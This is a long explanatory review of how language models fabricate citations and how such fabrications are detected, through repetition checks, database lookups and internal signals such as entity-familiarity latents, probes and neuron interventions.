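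They then questioned each model about its own titles in two ways. In the direct method, they asked ten times whether the paper existed. In the indirect method, they asked who wrote the paper in three separate sessions, so that the model could not see its earlier answers, and then had the model estimate how much the author lists overlapped. For GPT-4, the indirect method had an AUROC of 0.878, and the best direct wording had 0.887. The indirect method worked better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Combining the two methods gave the best results for every model.

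The indirect method works when the model's answers about an unknown paper are spread out. If the model gives answer i the probability aᵢ, two independent answers agree with probability Σ aᵢ². A model that gives one answer a 90 percent probability will repeat itself at least 81 percent of the time, while one that divides its probability equally among 50 answers will do so only 2 percent of the time. This agreement rate doesn't depend on whether the favored answer is true, so the method can't distinguish a confident mistake from knowledge.

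Some invented titles produce confident mistakes because they suggest a particular author. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and all three times named as its authors Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The small models trained on fictional biographies had the same weakness with unfamiliar people. The detector can also make the opposite error and flag a genuine paper, because a model may recognize a real title but not recall its authors, so its answers vary.

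These models are old, but newer ones also repeat real references more often than invented ones. Xu and colleagues measured this by sending the same request several times and calculating

stability = 1 − (number of different titles / total number of titles)

If 100 references contain 60 different titles, the stability is 0.4. The score was calculated separately for valid and invalid references. The table shows four of the 13 models.

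| Model | Stability, valid references | Stability, invalid references |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| Phi-4 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

Valid references had a higher recurrence score than invalid ones in every model. But DeepSeek's invalid references scored higher than Phi-4's valid ones, so no single cutoff works for all models.

Naser used repetition to filter references. When a model gave a reference in response to only one of three identical requests, the databases confirmed it 28.6 percent of the time, compared with 88.9 percent when the model gave it at least twice. Agreement between models worked even better. The databases confirmed 16.5 percent of titles that only one model supplied and 95.6 percent of titles that three or more supplied.

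Both filters favor well-known papers. More than a quarter of the references that appeared only once were confirmed as real, and the filter would discard them. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence that a reference is real when the models are related. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared far more of their titles than most pairs, presumably because they learned from similar data, which could also lead them to make the same mistakes.

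### Inventions that recur

Repetition does not show that a reference is genuine when a model keeps producing the same fabrication. Digital Humanities Now's *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* recounts how the education researcher Ben Williamson found papers citing an article he had never written and followed its spread through Google Scholar. The article was "Education Governance and Datafication", supposedly by Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva.

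Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarizes a later study of this phantom reference in 137 papers. The versions of the reference combine real authors, journals, dates and keywords, and nearly 30 percent of the cases were duplicates. For the same study, a chatbot wrote ten essays on datafication and school governance. About 9 percent of their references were invented, and one exactly matched the most common version of the phantom.

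Two processes could produce this pattern. If the model strongly associates Williamson and Piattoeva with the topic, it may assemble the same reference repeatedly. Researchers may also copy the reference from one another's papers, and it can then reach new models through training text or web search. The exact match in the essays is compatible with both processes.

The study began with a phantom reference already known to recur, so it can't show how common such cases are. In the benchmark, invalid references had low stability, and in the biomedical test, models rarely reproduced the fabrications from published papers. Both results suggest that most fabrications appear only once. But a filter that accepts repeated references would approve the few that do recur, which are also the most likely to spread.

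### Looking the record up

Looking up a reference shows whether a database holds a matching record, which the text alone can't show. With this added information, the total variation distance between real and invented references can be large even if they look identical. But the accuracy of the lookup depends on the database, the program that reads the reference and the rule for deciding what counts as a match.

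Detection can fail badly. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), a correction published in November 2026, revisits an audit of 50 survey papers about language models. The first version of the audit reported that 17 percent of the citations could not be found and blamed language models. The corrected version puts the share of fabricated references at 0.14 percent.

Most of the original figure came from errors in extracting citations from PDF files. Spaces disappeared during extraction, and the program treated the text after a DOI as part of it, so valid DOIs seemed not to resolve. İlter traced 731 of the 939 supposed phantoms to entries in the authors' own source files, and none of them was a fabrication. The program also extracted no citations from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the 13 fabrications that the second audit found.

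For the second audit, İlter read the bibliographies from the source files and treated an unanswered query as unknown, not as evidence of fabrication. Automatic checks confirmed 8,645 of 9,281 references. İlter then examined 326 doubtful ones, with Claude preparing the verdicts. Of these, 189 were real, either as cited or under a later title. Another 79 were items such as blog posts and theses, which the databases often omit, and 19 were scholarly works missing from the databases. Extraction had damaged 18 real references. Thirteen were fabrications, and the remaining eight were altered or unresolved.

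Other audits have also had to discard most of their alarms.

| Audit | References flagged | Confirmed as invalid or fabricated | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 2,530 | 739 | 29% |
| İlter, references not found or with another work's identifier | 49 | 5 | 10% |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | 464 | 30 | 6% |

When fabrications are rare, most of a check's alarms can be false even if it flags few genuine references. In İlter's row, the automatic check flagged 44 of about 9,000 genuine references, a specificity of 99.5 percent, but nine out of ten of its alarms were still wrong. Sorting out the alarms can take considerable work, and Xu and colleagues needed 16 people for about a month.

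### Fabrications that pass a lookup

İlter's automatic check also missed eight of the 13 fabrications, because their titles were similar enough to real ones to count as partial matches. Programs usually allow small differences between titles, since authors make typing errors and drop subtitles. But changing one word in a long title barely lowers the similarity score. "A randomized trial of vitamin D for the prevention of asthma in children" describes a different study if "eczema" replaces "asthma", but the two titles are 94 percent similar, which would pass the 90 percent threshold that Xu and colleagues used. İlter added a rule that every important word must have a close counterpart in the real title.

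A stricter threshold creates the opposite error. Even at 90 percent, the program flagged the "Twin-systems" citation, a real paper with a shortened title.

Nine of the 13 fabrications mixed parts of real publications, as the "Frankenstein" citations on GPTZero's list do. İlter calls these *chimeric references*. One credits "Large Language Models Have General Value-Based Biases" to Schramowski, Ceyda Turan and Nora Andersen in the journal *Patterns*. Schramowski did write a similar paper, but with Cigdem Turan, Nico Andersen and others, under another title and in another journal. Two chimeric references had the correct identifier of the paper they distorted, so anyone who clicked the link would have found a closely related work. An automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine, and İlter found the others by reading the entries.

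Fabricated references whose titles exactly match a real paper's are even harder to catch. *Testing Our Foundations* describes one with the title, venue and DOI of a real paper, but with other prominent researchers in the field listed as authors. Xu and colleagues compared only titles, so their program would accept it. İlter compared authors only for references that had already failed an earlier check, so that audit would probably accept it too. Both audits therefore undercount this kind of fabrication.

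Xu and colleagues checked 400 of the references their program had accepted, looking for missed cases, and found no errors. But that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.75 percent. At that rate, 2.2 million references would include more than 16,000 missed cases, over 20 times the 739 they confirmed. The real number may be far smaller, but a sample of 400 is too small to show that.

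Databases can also contain the fabrication itself. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. Xu and colleagues found one such entry for an article on detecting hardware tampering with thermal maps. Several papers cite it, but the volume and page numbers don't fit the journal, and no copy seems to exist. The wrong AugMix title has 220 citations in Google Scholar. A checker that accepts these entries would approve a false reference because other papers had cited it.

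The strongest evidence that a paper doesn't exist is its absence from a complete list of what the venue published. A 2022 security paper cited "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" as a paper from the OSDI 2021 conference. Searches in Google Scholar and DBLP found nothing, but the databases could have been incomplete. Xu and colleagues settled the question by checking the conference's entire proceedings, which don't include the paper.

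## Does a model register that it does not know an entity?

Looking up a reference checks it against the outside world. Interpretability researchers have searched for related information inside the model. They started by asking whether the hidden state, when a prompt names a basketball player or a film, depends on the model's ability to recall anything about it. This is a simpler question than whether a whole reference is real.

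Such a difference would signal *entity familiarity*, meaning how well a model recognizes a name. Familiarity doesn't guarantee a true answer, because a model can recognize a famous footballer and still credit the player with an invented title.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The numbers in a hidden state are hard to interpret directly. A *sparse autoencoder* approximates the hidden state as a sum of fixed directions, each with its own strength. It has many directions to choose from, but gives most of them a strength of zero for any one token. Researchers call each of these adjustable components a *latent*. For a hidden state x, the calculation has two steps:

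a(x) = JumpReLU(x W_enc + b_enc)

x ≈ a(x) W_dec + b_dec

The first step computes a score for every latent and sets it to zero if it is below that latent's threshold. With a threshold of 2, a score of 1.9 becomes 0 and a score of 2.5 stays 2.5. The second step multiplies each latent's direction by its resulting score and adds the results, which should roughly reproduce the original hidden state.

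Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty for each active latent, so the autoencoder learns to describe a hidden state with only a few latents. Researchers don't choose what each latent represents, but work it out after training by looking at which text activates it.

### Latents for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, applied ready-made sparse autoencoders to Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and had the model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the rest. A lucky guess could still put an entity in the wrong group.

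All these entities came from Wikidata, so the "unknown" ones were real too. The labels record only what the model could recall.

The researchers then examined the hidden state at the last token of each name, where the model has read the whole name. For every latent, they compared how often it was active on the two groups:

separation score = share of unknown entities − share of known entities

A latent that is active on 80 percent of unknown entities and 5 percent of known ones scores 0.75. Reversing the subtraction finds latents for known entities. To avoid latents that worked for only one type of entity, such as films, the researchers ranked each latent by its lowest score across the four types. They also excluded latents that were active on more than 2 percent of random tokens. The best latents were in the middle layers.

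In the 2-billion-parameter model, the top latent for unknown entities is active on "Michael Joordan", on an invented player called Wilson Brown, and on the altered titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The top latent for known entities is active on the genuine versions. The researchers also tested 283 real songs released after the models' training data ended, and found that the unknown-entity latents were active more often on them and the known-entity latents less often.

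### Steering a model to decline or invent

To test whether these latents affect what the model writes, Ferrando and colleagues added a latent's direction d to the hidden state while the model read a question:

x_new = x + αd

They chose an α that made the added vector about twice as long as the hidden state. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the unknown-entity direction made the chat version of the smaller Gemma model decline almost every time. Adding the known-entity direction made it decline slightly less often than it did without steering. In one example, the model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown but invented an answer when steered with the known-entity direction. In another, steering in the opposite direction made it decline to answer about a famous basketball player.

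The researchers also altered the model's weights so that no part of it could write to the unknown-entity direction. After that, it declined to answer much less often. The effects were similar but weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The autoencoders had been trained on the base model, yet the directions also worked in the chat model. This suggests that fine-tuning used a distinction already learned in pretraining.

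Steering also changed the model's attention. To recall a fact, the model first gathers information about a name at the name's last token. In later layers, units called *attention heads* move the relevant attribute to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. Several of these heads attend more strongly to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention to the name, even for known entities, and adding the known-entity direction increased it. The small models trained on fictional biographies also had to learn to attend to the name before they could recall anything about a person.

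The model's answers to direct questions reflected this information poorly. When asked "Are you sure you know" a given entity, the model leaned toward "yes" even for unknown ones. Steering shifted these answers, but only slightly when it used the known-entity direction.

### A default toward declining

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used another tool that breaks a model's computation into interpretable features, and traced how those features strengthen or suppress one another. When asked in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model said it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure, but it completed an unfinished sentence about him with "Pickleball" outside the chat format.

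The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default in any chat. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features associated with him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group and allow the model to answer "Basketball". On this account, a chat model declines to answer unless something in the question is familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" features.

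Some experiments supported the account. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan question, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical". But strengthening the features for unfamiliar names didn't make the model decline to answer about Jordan. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so the researchers think they have found only part of the mechanism.

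The account can explain one kind of false reference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real paper that Karpathy did not write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. The "known entity" features were weakly active for Karpathy's name, and when the researchers suppressed them enough, the model declined to name a paper by him too. The model had apparently recognized Karpathy's name but could not recall a paper he wrote.

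A request for articles on a topic could cause the same problem. The topic is usually familiar and the request may not name anyone, so nothing in it would activate the features for unfamiliar names. The model might then start writing a reference before it had recalled any particular article. This extrapolates from a single case, the Karpathy example.

### Does the model normally use this signal?

Pushing a hidden state far outside its usual range can have effects that never occur in ordinary use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, examined whether such effects explain the steering results. They confirmed that the published latents separate known from unknown entities in the smaller Gemma model, and that strong steering with the unknown-entity latent makes the model decline to answer. But when they set this latent to values it reaches on ordinary prompts, the model declined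 hardly any more often.

They also paired questions about known and unknown entities and copied a latent's value from the unknown one to the known one. They measured how much of the normal difference this reproduced:

installation strength = change in the rate of declining after copying / normal difference in the rate of declining

Suppose a model declines 10 percent of questions about known entities and 60 percent of questions about unknown ones. If copying the latent's value from the unknown-entity questions to the known-entity questions raises the first rate to 15 percent, it reproduces 5 of the 50 percentage points of difference, so the strength is 0.1. A strength of 1 would mean that copying the value reproduces the whole difference. The measured strength was small for both published latents.

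Another test used entities with both a common name and a rare one. The model answered more accurately when the question used the common name. Copying the known-entity latent's value from the common-name question into the rare-name question did not recover the lost accuracy.

The same methods found effects elsewhere. A separately fitted direction for refusing instructions changed the model's behavior at normal values. So did a set of 147 features that help a small model match verbs to singular and plural subjects. An insensitive test therefore probably doesn't explain the weak results for the familiarity latents.

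A single latent may capture only part of what a model represents about familiarity, so Che and Li also tested a broader direction, the difference between the average hidden states for known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying this direction's value from an unknown entity made the model much more likely to decline, but removing the direction had little effect, possibly because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma, removing it had more effect than adding it, perhaps because several components have to act together. Familiarity probably influences whether these models decline, but the latents found so far explain little of how it normally does so.

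Che and Li cite two other audits from 2026 that also complicate the original account. Galeone and colleagues found that detecting invented entities and steering a model to refuse can involve different directions. Vicentino found that, in a Qwen model, steering a single feature did not improve calibration and switching off several features increased hallucination.

### Famous, obscure and invented names

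The labeled entities in the Gemma experiment all existed, so the experiment could not directly test whether the signal distinguishes real names from invented ones. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested this on four Polish-language Bielik models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The test used 42 famous names, 42 obscure but real names and 42 invented names in each of four domains: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. The invented names follow the patterns of real Polish names. An example of this style is "Roman Lewandowicz", which resembles the name of the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

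Each model received a one-sentence question in Polish, such as who a person is, and Brzezinka recorded its internal activity at the last token of the question, before it wrote anything. One detector was a trained probe. Another needed no labeled examples and measured how widely activity was spread among a layer's neurons. If aᵢ is the activity of neuron i, then

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σ aⱼ²

concentration = Σ pᵢ²

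The concentration is 1 if one neuron accounts for all the activity, and 1/4 if four neurons are equally active and the rest are silent. Brzezinka also calculated the entropy of the same shares and used whichever measure separated the names better. The table gives the AUROC for athletes as a range over the four models.

| Comparison | Spread of activity | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Famous and invented names | 0.95–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 |
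| Famous and obscure names | 0.97–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Obscure and invented names | 0.70–0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |

Across all four domains, the spread of activity separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, and famous from obscure names with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00. The second result is more informative because an invented name may contain an odd sequence of letters that affects the model's activity, whereas obscure people have real names. Both detectors still separated these names from famous ones almost perfectly.

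The result for obscure and invented names is weaker than it looks, because Brzezinka reported the best layer for each model, and with many layers to choose from, one will often do fairly well by luck. When the labels for famous and invented names were randomly shuffled, the best layer still reached an AUROC of about 0.70 in one shuffle out of 20. The smallest model's score of 0.70 for obscure and invented names could therefore be luck. The probe's scores are clearly above that level. Part of what it detects may be the spelling of the invented names, although a model could also be slightly familiar with some of the obscure ones.

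The signal therefore tracks familiarity much more than existence, and is rather similar for a small village and an invented one. This seriously limits its use for checking references, because many real articles are obscure and a detector of unfamiliar names would flag them too. Brzezinka proposes having the model search for a source whenever a name is unfamiliar. This is a more suitable use because a search helps whether the name is obscure or invented.

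Larger models' answers show a similar overlap. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models what they knew about 4,685 people, tools, papers and other entities, and invited them to reply "unknown" if they didn't recognize one. A model received credit only for a specific, correct fact that wasn't in the question or easy to guess. On average, at most 2 percent of the models got credit for an invented person. The averages were not much higher for real people with documented achievements, at 3 percent for medalists in two of the academic olympiads and 9 percent for the people listed as authors on GPT-5's system card.

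Invented papers earned credit from 6 percent of the models, three times the maximum for invented people. Li and Shi explain that a descriptive title lets a model guess what the paper contains. They also asked models to report on their knowledge, and concluded that these reports reflect how well known such an entity would usually be in the training text, not what the model can recall.

### Degrees of familiarity

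Most entities fall between famous and obscure. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) sorted 1,200 real Polish entities into ten groups by Wikipedia page views, added 240 invented ones, and compared popularity with a probe's familiarity score in each of 12 models. The table shows the rank correlation among real entities, where 1 means that the score ranks them in exactly the same order as popularity and 0 means no relationship.

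| Model family | Training | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik (4 models) | Polish-focused from the start | 0.35–0.57 |
| PLLuM (3 models) | Further pretraining on Polish text | 0.28–0.36 |
| Gemma-4 (2 models) | Multilingual | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 (3 models) | Multilingual | 0.00–0.11 |

Qwen3's correlation stays close to zero from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't explain the pattern. The training text seems to matter. Further pretraining on Polish raised the correlation in two PLLuM models above that of the models they were built from, from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. This fits the evidence that models learn frequently mentioned entities better. Accuracy also rose with popularity, and the largest Bielik model answered correctly 6 percent of the time for the least popular group and 68 percent for the most popular.

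In the largest model of each family, a probe separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. A classifier given only the letters of each name reached 0.79. Spelling alone could therefore account for at least two thirds of the probe's improvement over chance, although this doesn't show that the probe relied on it. The real names also included famous ones, which makes the task easier than separating obscure names from invented ones.

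### From recognition to refusal

The Bielik models' familiarity signal almost never led them to refuse or hedge. In 2,520 answers about athletes, 1,680 of them about people who were obscure or didn't exist, Brzezinka found two refusals, both from the largest model, and one hedged reply. The signal was already strong in the smallest model, although under the stricter grading that model got none of the 42 questions about famous athletes right on all five attempts. The largest model got 19 right on all five.

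The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals. But Gemma-4 12B, given the same questions, declined all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure real ones and 7 of the famous ones. It was no more likely to decline every time for an invented athlete than for an obscure real one.

In the larger study of graded familiarity, the biggest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models each gave 1,600 answers without refusing. Gemma-4 12B declined 44 percent of questions about real entities and 62 percent of those about invented ones. It declined more than half the questions about real people in each of the three domains, but only 3 percent of those about real cities. Whether a model declines therefore depends both on what it recognizes and on its later training, which includes the incentives to guess.

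Brzezinka also steered Gemma-4 12B along a familiarity direction in one layer. Pushing famous athletes toward "unfamiliar" raised refusals from 24 to 100 percent. Pushing obscure and invented athletes toward "familiar" lowered refusals from 73 percent to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies instead. Random directions of the same size produced only garbled text at the strengths where the familiarity direction had its full effect. The familiarity direction was also almost unrelated to a direction for refusal, so it wasn't simply controlling refusal.

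This is strong evidence that familiarity can control refusal in that model. It doesn't show that the model's normal refusals depend on the same direction, because Brzezinka changed the hidden state at every token as the model wrote its answer. Che and Li's tests with normal values would address that question.

Recognizing a name can also lead a commercial model to answer when it should say that the answer can't be determined. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, gave three commercial models short texts about ordinary people who shared a name with a celebrity. One version said only that the person had joined a choir and was practicing every evening. They asked the models to label the person's occupation from the text alone, or to write that it could not be determined. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation 17 percentage points more often when the text used the celebrity's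 name than when the same text used a synthetic name. The effect appeared only with celebrities the model had recognized in an earlier test.

Nearly all these labels were true of the celebrity but had no support in the text. As with Karpathy, a familiar name seems to have made the model more likely to answer, although Wang and Song observed only the outputs. When the text stated a different occupation, none of the three models used the celebrity's instead.

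### Why some questions invite invention

The question itself may also affect whether a model invents an answer. A model might more readily name a country for an unfamiliar building than a chief executive for an unfamiliar company. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this depends on how the model represents the relation between the subject and the answer.

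For some relations, a single linear map approximately converts the model's representation of a subject into its representation of the answer. If s represents a landmark, the map predicts the representation of its country as

ô = Ws + b

Because W and b are the same for every landmark, the calculation produces a result for any subject, even one that doesn't exist, and the result is likely to resemble a country. For a relation that doesn't fit such a map, a model may depend more on what it has learned about the particular subject, so it would have less information to use when the subject is unknown.

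The researchers fitted a map for each relation on some real pairs and tested it on others. If o is the representation of the correct answer, the linearity score is

Δcos = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, so the score shows how much closer the map brings the subject to the correct answer.

They then asked four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters about synthetic subjects, using 15 relations and 200 questions for each, so the right response was always to decline. The models invented answers more often for relations with higher linearity scores, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84 depending on the model. The relation between a landmark and its country had a score of 0.94, and one model placed the fictional Tedoso Hall in the United States. The relation between a company and its chief executive had a score of only 0.62,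 but a model still invented a chief executive called Golan Vekstein for the fictional Dalete Systems.

Linearity also predicted the kind of mistake models made about real subjects. For relations with high linearity scores, wrong answers were more often of the right type, such as Nike as the maker of a product it didn't make. For relations with low scores, models more often invented a name, such as Salomon Menuhin for the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin. When models answered, they were more accurate on the more linear relations. The same structure may help a model both recall true facts and produce believable substitutes for facts it lacks.

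The causal part of this explanation is still a hypothesis. With only 15 relations, a correlation of 0.58 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Relations also differ in how many answers are possible. There are only 88 official constellations, so a model can easily guess one for an invented star whether or not it uses a linear map. Lu and colleagues found that linearity still helped predict invention after they allowed for some of these differences, but they couldn't fully separate the two explanations. A stronger test would disrupt the map inside a model and check whether the model then invents fewer answers.

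## Can a model's internal signals separate invented details from recalled ones?

Most of the familiarity experiments examined a name in the user's question. In a fabricated reference, the model itself writes the doubtful names, years and identifiers. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues built a detector for such details in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025). It scores every token as the model writes, so it could flag an invented author before the reference is complete.

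### Probes for invented names, dates and citations

The researchers asked models for long, detailed answers, including biographies, discussions of court cases and scientific citations. Claude Sonnet 4, using web search, picked out the names, dates and citations in each answer. It labeled each one as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers then trained probes on about 25,000 answers, some of them short answers to trivia questions. The simplest probe gives token i the score

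pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Here hᵢ is the token's hidden state at a layer near the end of the model, w and b are learned in training, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The score for a whole name or date is the highest score among its tokens, because the mistake may be in only one of them. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last two digits may be wrong.

A second version also trains *LoRA adapters*, small sets of extra weights added to the model's layers. These change the hidden states, so the adapted model can learn to compute a signal it didn't have before. The linear probe is therefore better evidence of what an ordinary model already represents.

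The researchers compared the probes with measures of the model's uncertainty, including the entropy of the next-token probabilities and *semantic entropy*, which groups several sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Detector | Long answers on many topics | Long medical answers | Trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
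| Next-token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with LoRA adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The probes weren't trained on any of the medical questions, so their performance there didn't depend on having seen that dataset. Their advantage is less consistent for short answers. On trivia questions with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, next-token entropy scored 0.94 and the linear probe scored 0.92.

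The best probe catches 72 percent of the hallucinated details in the long answers on many topics, with a threshold that wrongly flags 10 percent of the supported ones. If half the references from a chatbot were invented and the probe did equally well on them, about 88 percent of its flags would be right. Obeso and colleagues still consider the probe too unreliable for practical use. When they made a model stop answering whenever a score got too high, reducing errors by a worthwhile amount also meant losing about half the correct answers.

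Some of the labels are wrong too. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84 percent. In passages with planted errors, the labeling program found 729 of 904 errors and wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the unchanged details. The researchers also counted "insufficient information" as hallucinated, so a real article rarely mentioned on the web could get the same label as an invented one. Training would then reward a probe for flagging obscure records as fabricated.

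Obeso and colleagues also tested each probe on text that other models had written, and the AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. The detecting model processes the finished text and computes its own hidden states, so the probe can't be relying on traces inside the writing model of how it produced each detail. The probe may instead reflect whether the detecting model has learned the detail, or what fabricated text tends to look like. Probes on larger models did better, which suggests that what the model has learned matters, although larger models also had more adapter weights to train.

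### A separate signal for each field

In their study of citation styles, Chen and colleagues also trained probes on references specifically. They fed each reference that Qwen2.5-32B had generated back into the model, with markers around every field. A separate probe for each field used the hidden states of that field's tokens to predict whether the field was wrong. They kept all references on a given topic in the same set, either training or test, so a probe couldn't succeed by learning which topics the model handles badly.

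Probes tested on the same field they were trained on, such as authors or titles, had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92. On other fields, their AUROC fell to between 0.46 and 0.59, close to guessing. If Qwen had a single internal signal for invention, a probe trained on wrong authors should also have detected wrong titles.

Probes transferred between fields noticeably better in Mistral-Small-24B, so how separate the signals are depends on the model. The limited transfer between fields is consistent with *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025), which found that probes for errors generalize only between tasks that need similar skills. The broader success of the probes for names and dates doesn't contradict this, because a classifier trained on many kinds of detail at once can learn several separate signals.

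A probe's good score may have little to do with memory. The year probe did best at layer 2 of 64, with an AUROC of 0.83, and fell to 0.79 by layer 62. After two layers, a model has done little more than represent the tokens. The probe may just be detecting the year, because references with recent dates are much more likely to be invented. The author probe improved from 0.89 at layer 8 to 0.94 at layer 46, so the middle layers seem to add information about authors. But Chen and colleagues don't compare the probes with a classifier that uses only the text, so we can't tell how well the names alone would have predicted the errors.

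### Amplifying and silencing neurons

Chen and colleagues then looked for individual neurons associated with wrong fields. They measured how much each neuron contributes to the output of its feed-forward network:

contribution = |neuron's activity| × length of its output vector / length of the network's total output

Qwen2.5-32B has about 1.77 million such neurons. The researchers fitted a regression that predicts errors from as few neurons as possible, and repeated it on 20 random subsamples. They kept the neurons that the regression selected in more than 60 percent of the subsamples and that contributed more when the field was wrong. This left 224 neurons for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs.

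To test whether these neurons affect what the model writes, the researchers changed the neurons' activity while the model generated new references. The table shows the percentage of correct entries in each field when they changed the activity of that field's own neurons.

| Field | Unchanged | Activity multiplied by 4 | Silenced | Random neurons silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 4.7% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
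| Authors | 17.5% | 8.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 27.7% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 31.6% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 38.1% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

Amplifying the neurons lowered accuracy in all five fields, so they do influence the output. But the damage often spread to other fields. When the researchers quadrupled the activity of the title neurons, the share of correct author lists fell to zero and the share of correct DOIs to 2.4 percent. A large enough disturbance of many other neurons might do the same. Doubling the activity of the title neurons lowered title accuracy by only about three points.

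The evidence from silencing is weaker. Accuracy rose by about six points for titles and authors, barely changed for DOIs, and fell for years and venues. Each percentage comes from roughly 100 references, so a six-point gain is about six references.

In the random control, silencing at most one neuron in 8,000 lowered title accuracy by 16 points, which is also puzzling because so small a change should hardly matter. Either the results vary a lot between runs or something else in the procedure disturbed the model. Either way, the selected neurons look better compared with the random control than with the unchanged model. As with the neurons that favor the digit 1, the experiment shows that these neurons influence the output, but not that they are a main cause of the errors.

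### Wrong answers that come from real knowledge

A probe could fail for a more basic reason if a model sometimes produces false details the same way it produces true ones. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* by sorting wrong answers according to how much they depended on the person or thing in the question.

They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B unfinished sentences based on Wikidata, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Attention normally carries what the model knows about Obama from the name to the end of the sentence. The researchers blocked attention to the name and compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after. If P is the distribution with the name visible, Q the distribution with it blocked, and M their average, the difference is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

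JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the loss formula. JS is zero if blocking the name changes nothing, and its maximum is 1 bit.

Suppose the model completes the sentence about Obama's birthplace with "Chicago", though he was born in Honolulu. It gives "Chicago" a probability of 80 percent with the name visible and 10 percent with it blocked. If all other answers are grouped together, the divergence is about 0.40 bits. Now suppose the model gives "Portland" as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, about whom it has learned nothing. The probability of "Portland" is 6 percent with the name visible and 4 percent with it blocked, so the divergence is only about 0.002 bits. The names and cities are from Cheang and colleagues, but the probabilities are made up.

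The researchers used the average divergence for correct answers as the cutoff. They called wrong answers with a divergence above it *associated* and the rest *unassociated*. If the cutoff were 0.3 bits, "Chicago" would be associated and "Portland" unassociated.

Texts often mention Obama and Chicago together, so the same association can produce a true statement or a false one. Cheang and colleagues give "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" as the true one, but it is false. Obama studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and taught law in Chicago. Replacing "studied" with "taught law" makes the example work as they intended.

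Of Llama's 12,293 answers, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors. The researchers trained separate detectors to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives each detector's AUROC.

| Information available to the detector | Associated, Llama | Unassociated, Llama | Associated, Mistral | Unassociated, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
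| Hidden state at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

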